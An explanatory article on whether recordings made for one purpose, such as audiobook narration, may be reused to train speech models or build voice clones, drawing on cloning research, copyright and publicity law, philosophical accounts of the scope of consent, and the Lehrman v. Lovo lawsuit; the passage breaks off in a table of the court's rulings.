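# Consent Given for One Use and Reused for AI Training or Synthesis

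## How a recording made for one purpose ends up in a generative model

Repurposing a recording means using it for something other than what the person in it gave it for. Generative models have made this much more common. These programs produce new speech, pictures or text after processing many examples, so the companies that build speech and image generators need very large numbers of recordings. Many collections already exist, because people have read audiobooks, posed for stock photographs or spoken into a microphone for a study. The disputes are about whether these people's original agreement extends to the new use, who else could extend it, and what anyone can do once a company has built the model.

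In a hypothetical case, Ruth Adler, a professional narrator, records a ten-hour audiobook of a novel for a publisher. The publisher pays her, sells the audiobook and keeps the files. Four years later, it passes the files to a software company, which trains a speech model on them and sells its customers a voice that sounds like Ruth but has another name.

In February 2023, authors and narrators noticed that the distribution agreement of Findaway Voices, an audiobook company owned by Spotify, licensed their audiobook files to Apple for machine learning, according to Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier* (2023). The publishing reporter Jane Friedman noted that the wording had apparently been there since 2019. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, took the matter up and later told its members that Findaway and Apple had stopped using their files for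 training, according to TechSpot's *Voice actors lament Apple's misuse of their work for AI training*.

### From the files to a new sentence

A speech model learns from sound paired with text, so the software company first cuts Ruth's ten hours into short pieces and matches each piece to its words. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alania-2* how their commercial Turkish system splits a speaker's upload into utterances of 3 to 15 seconds, drops the noisy ones and transcribes the rest. Audiobooks suit this purpose unusually well because a trained reader speaks clearly from a text that already exists. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) recount in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* that LibriSpeech, one of the first large speech datasets, came from volunteers' readings of public-domain books.

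The company also needs a description of the voice. A speaker encoder, a small neural network, turns a clip into a fixed-length list of numbers (192 of them in several current systems), and clips of the same person yield similar lists. Engineers compare two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, a guide from a leading seller of cloned voices, describes the result as "a representation of a voice, not a recording of it".

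A synthesiser can use such a list as the pattern for new speech, and a security system can use it as a voiceprint to check whether a speaker is Ruth. Saygili and colleagues run a voiceprint check before they make their closest clones. With a similarity threshold of 0.45, tested on 13 consenting speakers, the check wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs.

Developers then train the model on many voices. In a common design, the model takes in a text and the sound so far and predicts the next fraction of a second of sound. The training procedure compares the prediction with the real recording and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can pronounce new text in a wide range of voices. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists recent systems trained on 50,000 to 5 million hours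 of speech. The largest figure is for the model in the Qwen team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Ruth's ten hours would make up 0.02% of the smallest of these collections and 0.0002% of the largest.

Adaptation to one voice can take either of two forms. With an "instant" clone nobody retrains anything: the company supplies a short reference clip along with the text, and the model generates speech to match. With a "professional" clone the company goes on training, using one speaker's recordings only. Saygili and colleagues leave the general model as it is and train a small add-on for each speaker, which takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. Across four speakers the add-on raised average similarity to the real voice from 0.65 to 0.77. ElevenLabs trains on more audio and takes longer, usually three to six hours, according to ElevenLabs' *What is the difference between Instant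 Voice Cloning and Professional Voice Cloning?*

The last step is synthesis. A customer types a sentence and the model produces it in Ruth's voice. The sentence need not come from the novel or be in a language Ruth speaks. The Qwen team adapted their model to one speaker with recordings in a single language, and the adapted model produced speech in ten languages. The same system can produce more than ten minutes of continuous speech.

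### How much audio a recognisable clone needs

Cloning a voice takes very little audio. The Qwen team put the minimum at three seconds of a voice that was not in the training data. More audio helps, but the point where it stops helping varies by system. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' ratings of similarity rose from 3.87 with a two-second reference to 4.02 with six seconds, then barely changed. Saygili and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.56 with 5 seconds and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but at 60 seconds their instant clones produced garbled speech. In *RSE-TTS* (2026), a test on 30 speakers, similarity was still rising at 24 seconds. These scores come from different tests, so only the trend within each one means much. The commercial service ElevenLabs requires at least 10 seconds for an instant clone and recommends one to two minutes. For a professional clone, it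 asks for 30 to 180 minutes.

By these figures, Ruth's audiobook contains several times the audio needed for a professional clone. A bookshop's free preview would probably be enough for an instant clone, so even perfect security for the publisher's files would not protect her voice.

Listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the original speaker's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' instant tool, using only each person's answers to two prompts. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener made that mistake on only 11% of trials.

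These listeners had never heard the speakers before, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that someone who knows a voice well may be harder to fool. At least one anecdote suggests otherwise. 赖 and 张 (2026) report in *AI“偷”走我的声音* ("AI 'stole' my voice") that Shen Anyu, a Chinese voice actor, could hear something mechanical in the clones of his voice that circulate online, but his parents could not and kept asking him whether he had recorded the videos.

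### General training and digital replicas

Ruth could object separately to the software company using her recording as a tiny part of a general model and to it selling a digital replica, a synthetic voice recognisable as hers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) defines a digital replica as a video, image or audio recording made "to realistically but falsely depict an individual".

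Training on someone's recordings and replicating their voice can each happen without the other, though people often confuse them. A model that can clone an unseen voice from three seconds of audio can replicate Ruth's even if the company left all her files out of its training data. A company could also train on her ten hours of recordings and offer only voices that belong to no real person. The two standard voices of *Alania-2* are like this, since its designers started from invented voices and picked two in a blind comparison. A larger speech model generated about 90% of *Alania-2*'s training audio, and *Alania-2* inherited that model's intonation. Recordings used to train one model can therefore shape a later product whose makers never had them.

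The main threat from general training is lost work. Andy Garcia-Ruse, a narrator whom AppleInsider quoted during the Findaway dispute, objected to training something "for which the purpose is to take our place". The Swedish audiobook service Storytel already lets listeners choose an AI voice instead of the original reader, according to Fokus' *Vem är egentligen rösten?* (2026). A developer can answer that Ruth's 0.0002% made no perceptible difference and that the model would compete with her just as well without it. The arithmetic supports that answer, but it also means that no single narrator could prevent the competition by refusing, which is why narrators tend to raise the objection through unions.

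It is unclear how far AI has replaced human narrators. *Who is Narrating the Future?* (Cox, 2026) reports a survey of 85 audio professionals for the Frankfurt Book Fair. About 85% used AI somewhere in production, but only 17% used it in more than six phases of the work. Respondents said AI was used alongside people, including in narration. However, the respondents were studios, publishers and distributors, and narrators might have answered differently.

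A replica also takes work away from the voice's owner, and more directly, because clients can get the voice they want without hiring that person. Shen lost orders and income after clones of his voice spread. In *AI克隆了我的声音，抢走了我的工作* ("AI cloned my voice and took my job"), Sleepy and Menmen (2026) describe what appears to be the same case, in which clients cited the free clone to bargain down his fee. Video platforms then began to classify the voice as AI-generated and restrict its reach, even in his own new recordings.

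Two further harms rarely arise from general training. One is that people are credited with words they never spoke. The Chinese actor came across a video in which his cloned voice said how dull life was, the kind of line he avoided when taking on work. One of the 20 voice actors whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed reported AI-generated pornography made with an anime character the actor had voiced. The other is loss of control. An interviewee explained that after delivering a file, he could learn what a client did with it only by coming across the result by chance. The interviews show that such things happen to working actors, but not how often. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a lawsuit in New York, two voice actors accuse a company of selling clones of their voices.

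Some people are willing to have their voices replicated. The U.S. Copyright Office cites the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke and who used generative AI to help release his first song in over a decade. The Office also lists the ability to earn money by licensing one's voice as a benefit. Ruth might gladly have sold a replica of her voice if the buyer paid her price and agreed to limits on what it could be made to say.

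### Three legal interests in one recording

Ruth's publisher may be right that it "owns the recording" and still lack the power to permit everything the software company did, because at least three legal interests attach to the same ten hours of audio.

| Interest | What it covers | Who holds it in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the recording | Copying, selling and adapting those particular sounds | The publisher, if her contract transferred it |
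| Right in voice or likeness | Use of a voice that people can recognise as hers | Ruth |
| Data protection rights | Handling of information about an identifiable person | Ruth, while the publisher and the software company owe her duties |

Copyright protects the recording and not the voice. People's voices and likenesses cannot be copyrighted even when a copyrighted work captures them, as Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas* points out. The company copies Ruth's files in order to train on them, so copyright matters at that stage. A new sentence in her voice may reproduce no part of the recording at all. (The novel's text has a copyright of its own, usually the author's.)

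The law protects voice and likeness in different ways. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. Its scope varies by state and sometimes excludes non-commercial replicas, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report*. Chinese law protects the voice under personality rights, and a Beijing court decided *Yin v. Company A* on that basis in 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office wants Congress to create a federal right for everyone, famous or not. It would make people liable for distributing an unauthorised replica, but not for creating one alone. It would largely exclude general training, which need not produce a replica.

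Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), treats a recording of an identifiable person as information about that person. A speaker who sells the copyright in a recording keeps her data protection rights. A voiceprint is even more sensitive because it can identify her elsewhere, for instance to a bank that verifies callers by voice. Saygili and colleagues ask speakers for separate consent before comparing their voiceprints.

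An actor in Sharma and colleagues' study made much the same distinction from experience, saying that actors had signed away "the right to the performance and not the voice print". That may be an optimistic reading of any particular contract.

### Consent, licence and release

People often use "consent", "licence" and "release" loosely in these disputes. Consent is a person's agreement to an act that would otherwise wrong them. It depends on what the person agreed to, which a signature may not record accurately. A licence is permission from the holder of a right to do something the right covers. The holder keeps the right, whereas an assignment transfers it. The Copyright Office would let people license their replica rights but not assign them outright. A release is a document in which a person permits stated uses of their voice or picture and gives up claims over those uses. Photographers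 call theirs a model release, where "model" means the person in the picture.

The person who grants a licence may not be the person in the recording. In the Findaway agreement, the rights holder granted Apple its licence, and for many audiobooks the rights holder is the author or publisher, not the narrator. One of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees described a voice-replication clause in an exhibit to an audiobook contract, which the publisher signed and the actor never saw. Automated consent checks can also rely on someone other than the speaker. For an instant voice clone, Saygili and colleagues ask the customer to state that the speaker has agreed, and they acknowledge that this statement is the only safeguard against misuse. For a professional clone, they require the speaker to read a random sentence live.

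Suppose Ruth transferred the copyright to her publisher and signed a release for advertisements promoting the novel. The publisher can license the software company to copy the files. But her release does not mention a synthetic voice for sale to strangers, and the licence by itself does not change her claims over her voice and personal data.

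## What a consent covers

A permission usually covers things that nobody mentioned. Ruth never listed the shops that could sell her audiobook or the engineer who could cut out her coughs, but she wouldn't object to either. So we can't tell whether she permitted a synthetic voice just from the fact that her release doesn't mention one. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) defines the scope of a consent as the range of actions that a person permits by giving it. Philosophers disagree about what determines that range, and their answers differ most when the wording is broad.

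### Consent as a waiver

Before Ruth agrees to anything, other people have duties not to secretly record her, sell her performance or attribute to her words she never spoke. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, treat consent as a way of waiving such duties selectively. When Ruth consents, she waives some duties for some people and leaves the rest in place.

Manson's chapter "The Scope of Consent" (2018) explains that people who consent keep their rights and make a limited exception to them. Someone who lends her car to a neighbour has not also lent him her catapult, or lent the car to anyone else. Ruth can likewise let the publisher sell her reading and keep her claim over the use of her voice. An exception she makes for the publisher does not automatically extend to a software company.

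People consent to an act "under a certain description", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Similarly, a woman can believe that the man at the next table is drunk without believing that the mayor is drunk, if she doesn't know that the man is the mayor. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that consent to a proposal does not automatically carry over to its logical implications, its consequences or its more specific features. In one of her examples, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has consented to the test but not to receiving the bad news.

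Suppose Ruth agreed that her publisher could "share the files with distribution partners", and the publisher uploaded them to a company that sells audiobooks and builds speech models. That upload might count both as sharing with a distribution partner and as supplying material for a synthetic narrator. On O'Neill's view, Ruth agreed only to the sharing, even though the same upload did both.

Applied strictly, this rule would permit almost nothing. Manson imagines a patient who lets a clinician take her blood with a syringe that, unknown to her, came from Scotland. She never agreed to a Scottish syringe, yet the clinician does not wrong her. Manson concludes that people can permit more than they knowingly agree to. The patient has to know that the act, piercing her skin, is of a kind that would violate her rights without her consent, and she has to intend to make an exception for it. She does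 not have to know where the syringe came from, because nobody has a general duty to avoid using Scottish syringes.

Manson's test helps to sort the things Ruth did not know. The brand of microphone, like the origin of the syringe, affects none of her claims. A replica does affect her claim over her voice. General training is harder to classify. If it infringes no claim of hers beyond the copying she allowed, the publisher can treat it as another unmentioned detail, like the microphone.

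### Intention, communication and evidence

Dougherty's book compares three accounts of what determines the scope of consent. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates them with an owner who lets a friend stay in her summer home, where the question is whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog.

On the intention account, an act falls within the owner's consent if and only if she intends to release the friend from the duty not to do it. The argument for this view appeals to autonomy. As the book's chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* puts it, there is little value in controlling whether you consent unless you also control what you consent to. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) defends the underlying idea that consent is an attitude, which can exist without anyone expressing it.

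Mistakes cause trouble for this account. The owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. She intended to permit only a retriever that does not exist, and may even have privately intended to keep Labradors out. Most people would still say that the friend may bring the Labrador. Woodard notes that defenders of the account can reply that the friend had no consent, but that nobody could blame him for thinking he did. That reply keeps the theory consistent, but it also means that people can wrong each other while doing exactly what the other person told them they could do.

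On the successful communication account, an act falls within the owner's consent when the friend also correctly interprets her as intending to permit it. The argument is that people do not really control what others do unless the others act because of the consent. The Labrador is a problem for this account too, since the friend cannot grasp an intention the owner never had.

A further difficulty is that the other person may misunderstand a withdrawal or never read it. In Dougherty's example, a head of department ends meetings with a set phrase, intending it to withdraw the visitor's permission to stay in the office. As a prank, colleagues tell a newcomer that the phrase means he may stay and admire the bookshelves. The newcomer misunderstands, but his permission has still ended. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, finds the example unrealistic,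 because people who politely end a conversation are rarely cancelling a permission, but he agrees that withdrawal does not depend on the other person's understanding. If it did, a publisher could keep Ruth's permission in force by not opening her emails.

Dougherty's own view is the evidential account. Consent, on this view, is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else acts, and its scope depends on the evidence for interpreting that behaviour. Ichikawa quotes the central principle, which in plainer words is that an act falls within the consent X gives Y, at a given time, if and only if:

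1. X is giving consent at that time, or gave it earlier and has not revoked it;
2. the reliable evidence available to Y sufficiently supports the interpretation that X intends the consent to apply to the act; and
3. the evidence Y would have after making the inquiries Y ought to make also supports it.

Evidence is "reliable" if both people must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include conventions, earlier dealings and what Y knows of X's preferences, and no kind of evidence automatically outranks the rest. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding. Dougherty's reason for the account is that people use consent to justify their actions to the person who gave it, so they need evidence that both can cite.

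Ichikawa objects by describing a patient who agrees, in faltering English, to a procedure. The doctor cannot be sure that the patient meant to allow a biopsy, so on Dougherty's principle the consent does not cover one. The doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and becomes confident that the patient did. On the same principle, the consent now covers the biopsy, although the patient has done nothing new. Ichikawa thinks it more natural to say that the patient consented from the start and that the doctor had a separate duty to check. On this view, a doctor who did the biopsy without checking would be careless but would not have committed an assault.

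Woodard's worry is more practical. To apply the principle, people must judge what both sides would reasonably accept as evidence, and Dougherty does not define "reasonably". Two people who already disagree about a consent will probably also disagree about what evidence is reasonable to accept.

### Three wordings for the same recording

Suppose that Ruth had never thought about synthetic voices when she signed her contract and that the publisher did not mention them. The table shows whether, under each account, she permitted a replica of her voice.

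| Wording | Intention | Successful communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For this audiobook only" | No | No | No |
| "For any purpose in any medium" | Only if she meant to waive every claim, including over her voice | Only if she meant that and the publisher understood it | Disputable: the words favour it, while the setting and the stakes count against it |
| Nothing about further uses | No | No | No, unless selling replicas was a known practice in the trade |

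"For this audiobook only" gives the same result on every account, but its limits are still unclear in some cases. Suppose Ruth mispronounces a character's name and the publisher corrects it with a clone of her voice. The correction is for this audiobook. On the intention account, it still falls outside her consent if she meant to allow only words she had actually read. On the communication account, the publisher must also have understood that she meant this. On the evidential account, the publisher can point to the ordinary practice of editing, but asking Ruth to record the word again would have been so easy that the publisher probably had a duty to do it.

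The accounts give different results for a consent "for any purpose in any medium". Suppose two narrators sign these words in identical circumstances. One takes them to mean CDs, downloads and radio. The other means to let the publisher do whatever it likes with her voice, and never wants to hear about it again. On the intention account, only the second narrator has permitted a replica. The communication account also requires that her publisher understood her to be giving up that much. On Dougherty's account, the answer is the same for both narrators, because both publishers have the same evidence.

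It is less clear what that verdict would be. A developer can argue that "any purpose" should be read literally, and that the Labrador case shows why the public meaning of words should override private assumptions. But the words appear in a contract to narrate a novel, and the fee paid for ten hours of reading. A replica could also take work from Ruth or say things she would refuse to say, and one email would have removed the doubt. For a replica, these considerations seem to outweigh the developer's argument. General training fits the wording more easily because it attributes nothing to Ruth.

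Dougherty's principle applies at the time of the act, so the publisher has to consider the evidence it has when it passes on the files, four years after the recording. By then narrators may have objected publicly to such deals, as they did over Findaway in 2023, and a publisher that knows this has a reason to ask. Ruth's consent could therefore narrow without her doing anything, which troubles Ichikawa. In his view, a publisher that failed to ask the second narrator would have been careless with her rights but would still have had her consent.

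When the contract does not mention further uses, much depends on who had the duty to speak. Manson observes that people leave most of a consent unstated and rely on shared background knowledge. Anyone who wants to depart from that background should say so. On the view that consent is a public act, like a promise, a clinician does not wrong a patient by using a Scottish syringe if she has kept quiet about her phobia of Scottish objects. A developer could make the same argument about Ruth if training on audiobooks was as routine as editing them when she signed. If it was not, the publisher was departing from the background and should have told her.

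O'Neill gives a further reason for caution about treating silence as consent. People fail to object because they have not noticed what is happening, are tired, or fear the consequences. A narrator who depends on a publisher for her next job may have all these reasons, so her failure to protest is poor evidence that she agrees.

The accounts also differ when a narrator is privately willing but has said nothing. In another of Dougherty's cases, an anarchist is happy for anyone to use his property but has never told anybody. A joyrider breaks into his car, drives it around and returns it. Ichikawa agrees with Dougherty that the joyrider acted without consent. But if consent is purely an attitude, the anarchist may already have given it, and so might a narrator who had secretly decided to let her publisher do anything.

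### Consent to technology that does not exist yet

Suppose now that Ruth had recorded the novel in 1990 and signed the words "for any purpose in any medium". There is an argument on which the wording would make no difference:

1. A consent covers an act only if the person giving it understood what the act would involve.
2. Nobody can understand what an act would involve if it depends on a technology that does not exist yet.
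3. In 1990, no technology could turn an audiobook into a convincing voice for any text.
4. Therefore, Ruth's consent did not cover a synthetic voice, whatever words she signed.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, offer a version that applies even to people who sign today. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They accept that people can consent to the initial use of their data for training, but argue that nobody can meaningfully consent to the outputs, because these are endless and unforeseeable. They call this the scope problem. Their example is a voice actor who supplies recordings for a speech system and explicitly permits their use for audiobook narration. The trained model could then imitate the actor making political endorsements, giving financial advice or delivering hate speech.

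The weak point is the demand for understanding in premise 1. People who lend a camera usually have no idea what pictures the borrower will take, as Manson points out, and people who lend a car do not approve each turn. He compares consent to a request for five red apples. Very many different apples would satisfy the request, but green ones would not. All consent is broad in this sense, and it still has limits. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, goes further and argues that neither ignorance nor false belief by itself makes a decision less autonomous. (If the publisher lied about its purpose, there is a separate question about whether the consent was valid at all.)

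An open-ended permission also covers uses made possible by later inventions. Someone who gives a friend a piano cannot complain when the friend fits it with electronics that nobody had imagined at the time of the gift. People sign a power of attorney, which lets someone else handle their legal or financial affairs, because they cannot predict which decisions will come up. An attorney appointed in 1990 could later pay the bills through online banking. Manson similarly argues that people who give blood samples for research can permit studies that nobody has designed yet without permitting the sale of their data to insurers.

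Gifts and bequests transfer an object, and the previous owner has no further claim over it. Ruth could transfer her tapes and copyright in the same way, but her voice would still identify her. A power of attorney is closer to Ruth's contract because it concerns the person's own affairs, but the attorney generally has to act in that person's interests, and the person can usually cancel the arrangement while mentally capable. These safeguards protect the person from decisions they didn't foresee. A publisher with a perpetual licence for "any purpose" may owe Ruth no comparable duty.

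So a general permission can be valid without being informed about each use, and premise 1 is false as stated. A weaker and more plausible premise is that people must understand what kind of act they are permitting and which of their claims they are giving up. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a similar requirement. On its account, people need only understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are being asked to consent to. The last condition requires both sides to share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change.

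Even this modest requirement affects Ruth's case. Neither online streaming nor voice replicas existed in 1990, but streaming is a new way of delivering the reading she agreed to sell. She and her publisher both understood that strangers would pay to hear her read the novel. A replica produces sentences she never read, which involves a claim that she and her publisher may never have discussed. The novelty of the technology is a reason to doubt that "any purpose in any medium" referred to that claim, though it does not by itself put replicas outside her consent.

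If Ruth had written "You may imitate my voice by any means, including means nobody has invented, and make it say anything", the doubt would disappear. She might have been reckless, and a court might still refuse to enforce the promise, but she would have known which claim she was waiving. Not knowing how speech models work would matter no more than a car owner not knowing the route.

The voice actor in Pistilli and Trevelin's example gave a narrower consent, for audiobook narration, which excludes political endorsements and hate speech whether or not anyone foresaw them. The actor's problem is therefore enforcement, because it is hard to make others respect the limit once the company has trained the model. *Consentful by design* (2026) looks for remedies in biomedical AI, including work on data provenance (records of where data came from). Such records might help a later developer learn of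 a limit, but they would not compel anyone to observe it.

Pistilli and Trevelin also describe what they call the autonomy trap. People exercise their autonomy when they consent to training, but the resulting system may later reduce it, for instance by producing synthetic versions of them that act against their values. That loss is real, but it does not by itself make the consent invalid, because people also narrow their future options when they sell a house or take a job abroad. The argument better supports letting people limit or end the permission than denying that they gave it.

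How long a permission lasts is separate from how much it covers. Manson describes a man who asks for a kiss, hears "Oh yes, darling, do!", leaves the room and comes back twenty years later to collect it. Nobody stated a time limit, but there plainly was one. Permission in a recording contract lasts longer, and publishers need to know that they can keep selling a book. Still, narrators who agree to training may be relying on what the technology can do at the time. Nearly all the creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) thought that generative AI was not yet advanced enough to replace their work, but many worried about how it might advance. The study concludes that asking for consent only once, at the beginning, could harm them later.

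Pistilli and Trevelin draw their standard of consent from medicine, where patients must have adequate information, the capacity to decide and a free choice. Manson treats informed consent as a distinct doctrine that places duties of disclosure on doctors and researchers. If publishers have similar duties towards narrators, a publisher that failed to explain a sweeping clause has done something wrong even if the clause covers the use. But Manson and O'Neill argue that informed consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better.

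### Whether training needs consent at all

All of this assumes that Ruth has a claim to waive. This is plausible for a replica, but developers can dispute it for general training. People learn from each other's work without asking, and a narrator who has picked up Ruth's pacing from her audiobooks owes her nothing. If training is relevantly similar, it does not wrong her, so developers would not need her permission and the limits of her consent would not matter.

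In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, Bozenhard (2026) discusses two attempts by the philosopher James McIntyre to find a claim that would restrict AI training but not human learning. McIntyre first considers giving creators something like a patent, which would let them block a wide range of uses of their work. Human learners could override it by appealing to freedom of thought, a right that AI models lack. But McIntyre doubts that authorship gives anyone such extensive rights.

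His preferred argument compares websites with art galleries. A gallery can let visitors look at the pictures but forbid photographs. Likewise, the owner of a website can admit human readers but block programs that collect training data. Creators can then negotiate with the owner for protection. Bozenhard objects that most creators have little bargaining power over galleries or large platforms, and that some platforms train on their users' work themselves. Ruth's case illustrates the difficulty, because the publisher that controls the files also wants to pass them on.

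Bozenhard instead proposes what he calls inspirational responsibility. Human creators can be praised, blamed or asked for their reasons when they borrow from others, but an AI model cannot. He argues that this difference justifies restricting training, because creative work depends on people answering for what they take. He considers the obvious objection that developers can answer for what they train on, and responds that responsibility might then be spread too widely. That seems less convincing when a single company has chosen to use a particular narrator's files. He also leaves open what property right would follow from his idea, so the case for a claim against general training remains unfinished. The claim against a replica does not depend on that case.

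Another response is to stop relying on individual consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which a group of people deliberates about a use of data. In one of its imagined scenarios, developers want to train models on images that people uploaded to websites. Many of the images show people who were never tagged and so never had a chance to consent. A national data protection authority surveys several thousand people and then convenes assemblies, including one with women and racialised people. Assembly members learn how the models work before they discuss the use.

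A decision by an assembly of narrators would carry more weight than one narrator's refusal, and the assembly could learn more about training than Ruth could on her own. On the waiver view, however, its vote would not be her consent, since people can normally waive only the duties others owe them. The assembly could set rules for training on audiobooks in general, but the company would still have to ask Ruth before using a voice recognisable as hers.

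## When the purpose was misstated

In some cases, the speaker relies on a purpose the buyer stated at the start, and it turns out to be false. Ruth's publisher, by contrast, never lied to her about what it would do with her reading.

A misstated purpose may put the later use outside the consent while the rest of it stands, or it may make the whole consent invalid. Suppose a company pays Ruth to read 500 sentences for a study of regional accents, then sells a clone of her voice. If only the clone falls outside her consent, the company may still keep the files and study her accent. If the lie about the purpose made her consent invalid, the company had no permission to record her, and she can object even to the accent study.

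### Deal-breakers

Philosophers have mostly argued about this with examples of people who lie to get sex. Many people think that lying about one's job, say, is only a minor wrong. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that it is a serious one whenever the truth would have been a deal-breaker for the other person. In outline:

1. People permit only what they intend to permit.
2. If some feature of an encounter is a deal-breaker for a person, she does not intend to permit an encounter with that feature.
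3. So anyone who lies to hide the feature has sex with her without her valid consent.
4. Having sex with someone without valid consent is seriously wrong.

The feature can matter even if it seems trivial to everyone else, because people decide for themselves what they will accept. A recording session is less intimate than sex, so the wrong may be less serious, but the first two steps apply equally well. If Ruth would never have read a line for a company that builds synthetic voices, she did not consent to the session that took place.

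The first step is the intention account of scope. Dougherty later adopted an evidential account, on which a deal-breaker that Ruth had never mentioned might not limit her consent.

Manson (2017), in *How Not to Think about the Ethics of Deceiving into Sex*, defends the more common view that some lies, such as impersonating someone's partner, undermine consent, while others, such as lying about one's pets, don't. He thinks Dougherty has not shown that hiding a deal-breaker always means there was no consent. A person's reasons for agreeing are different from the limits of what she agrees to. Someone who would have refused had she known about the pets agreed for a bad reason, but she may still have waived her right.

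Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, accept Dougherty's verdict but reject his explanation. The first two steps of his argument do not depend on a lie, so they imply that an innocent mistake would also invalidate consent. If Ruth wrongly assumed that her publisher was a family firm, and would have refused to work for a conglomerate, the publisher would have recorded her without consent even though it had not misled her. Bromwich and Millum avoid this result by separating two requirements. The person must understand what she is agreeing to, which takes fairly little knowledge, and the other party must not control her decision by giving her false information. A lie can violate the second requirement even when she meets the first.

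The three views seem to have these implications for a misdescribed recording job:

| What happened | Dougherty (2013) | Manson (2017) | Bromwich and Millum (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer says "research" but already plans a clone | No valid consent to the session, if the clone is a deal-breaker | Consent to the session and the research, but not to the clone | No valid consent to the session |
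| The buyer sincerely plans research and later sells a clone | Consent to the research only | Consent to the research only | Consent to the research only |
| The buyer lies about who it is but uses the recordings as described | No valid consent, if its identity is a deal-breaker | Valid consent, though the lie is a wrong of its own | No valid consent |
| The speaker is mistaken about the buyer through nobody's fault | No valid consent, if its identity is a deal-breaker | Valid consent | Valid consent |

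None of the three would let the company sell the clone. Ruth needs the stronger claim, that her consent was invalid, only if she also wants to stop the research or if the lie was about something other than the use.

A company could reply that buyers routinely keep their plans private. A developer who buys a field without mentioning the planned shopping centre may get it cheaply, but few people would say that the farmer never agreed to sell. This reply is compatible with Bromwich and Millum's account, because keeping quiet differs from lying unless the buyer has a duty to speak. The reply is much weaker when the seller asks what the buyer intends and gets a false answer.

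### The messages on Fiverr

Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, say they did ask. In May 2024 they sued Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, that sells synthetic voice-overs by subscription. Their account is set out in the *Opinion and Order* (2025) in which Judge J. Paul Oetken decided, in July 2025, which of their claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

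On 29 October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" approached Sage on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace. The actors allege that he was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. Sage asked what the recordings were for, and he answered that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, which would "only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort". She asked him to confirm that nobody would broadcast them, and he repeated his answer. She delivered the recordings and Lovo paid her $400.

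In May 2020 "User25199087", whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only" and said the research would be internal and academic. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for any other project. He also asked for confirmation that nobody would repurpose the script and use it in a different order, which is roughly what a speech synthesiser does. The employee agreed to both requests, and Lehrman delivered 104 recordings for $1,200.

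On 11 July 2023 the actors listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard what they took to be Lehrman's voice in a narration he had never recorded. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had worked on the podcast, confirmed that the voice came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lehrman then found that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow". According to the complaint, this was the software's default voice and customers may have used it in thousands of projects. Sage found that Lovo was selling hers as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played her original recording alongside the clone in a pitch to investors in spring 2020 and had put the presentation on YouTube.

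The actors' lawyers sent Lovo a cease-and-desist letter in August 2023. Lovo replied that Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman were "fictitious characters" and confirmed that it had made them from the Fiverr recordings. It called its use "fully permissioned" and said that sales had been negligible and that it had removed both voices anyway. The actors say the voices stayed available.

If the allegations are true, neither actor's consent covered the clone on any of the three philosophical views. It is harder to tell whether Lovo lied from the start or changed its plans. In Sage's case, the dates suggest a lie. According to the complaint, as summarised in Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a Lovo representative also played her recordings at CES, a technology trade show, in 2020. CES takes place in January, so this would have been about ten weeks after the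 first message. The dates are weaker evidence in Lehrman's case, because the earliest uses of his clone in the complaint come later.

### Promises in a chat window

Oetken let four kinds of claim proceed and gave the actors a second chance at one more.

| Claim | Outcome in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds |
| Use of a voice without written consent (New York Civil Rights Law) | Proceeds |
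| Misleading consumers (New York General Business Law) | Proceeds |
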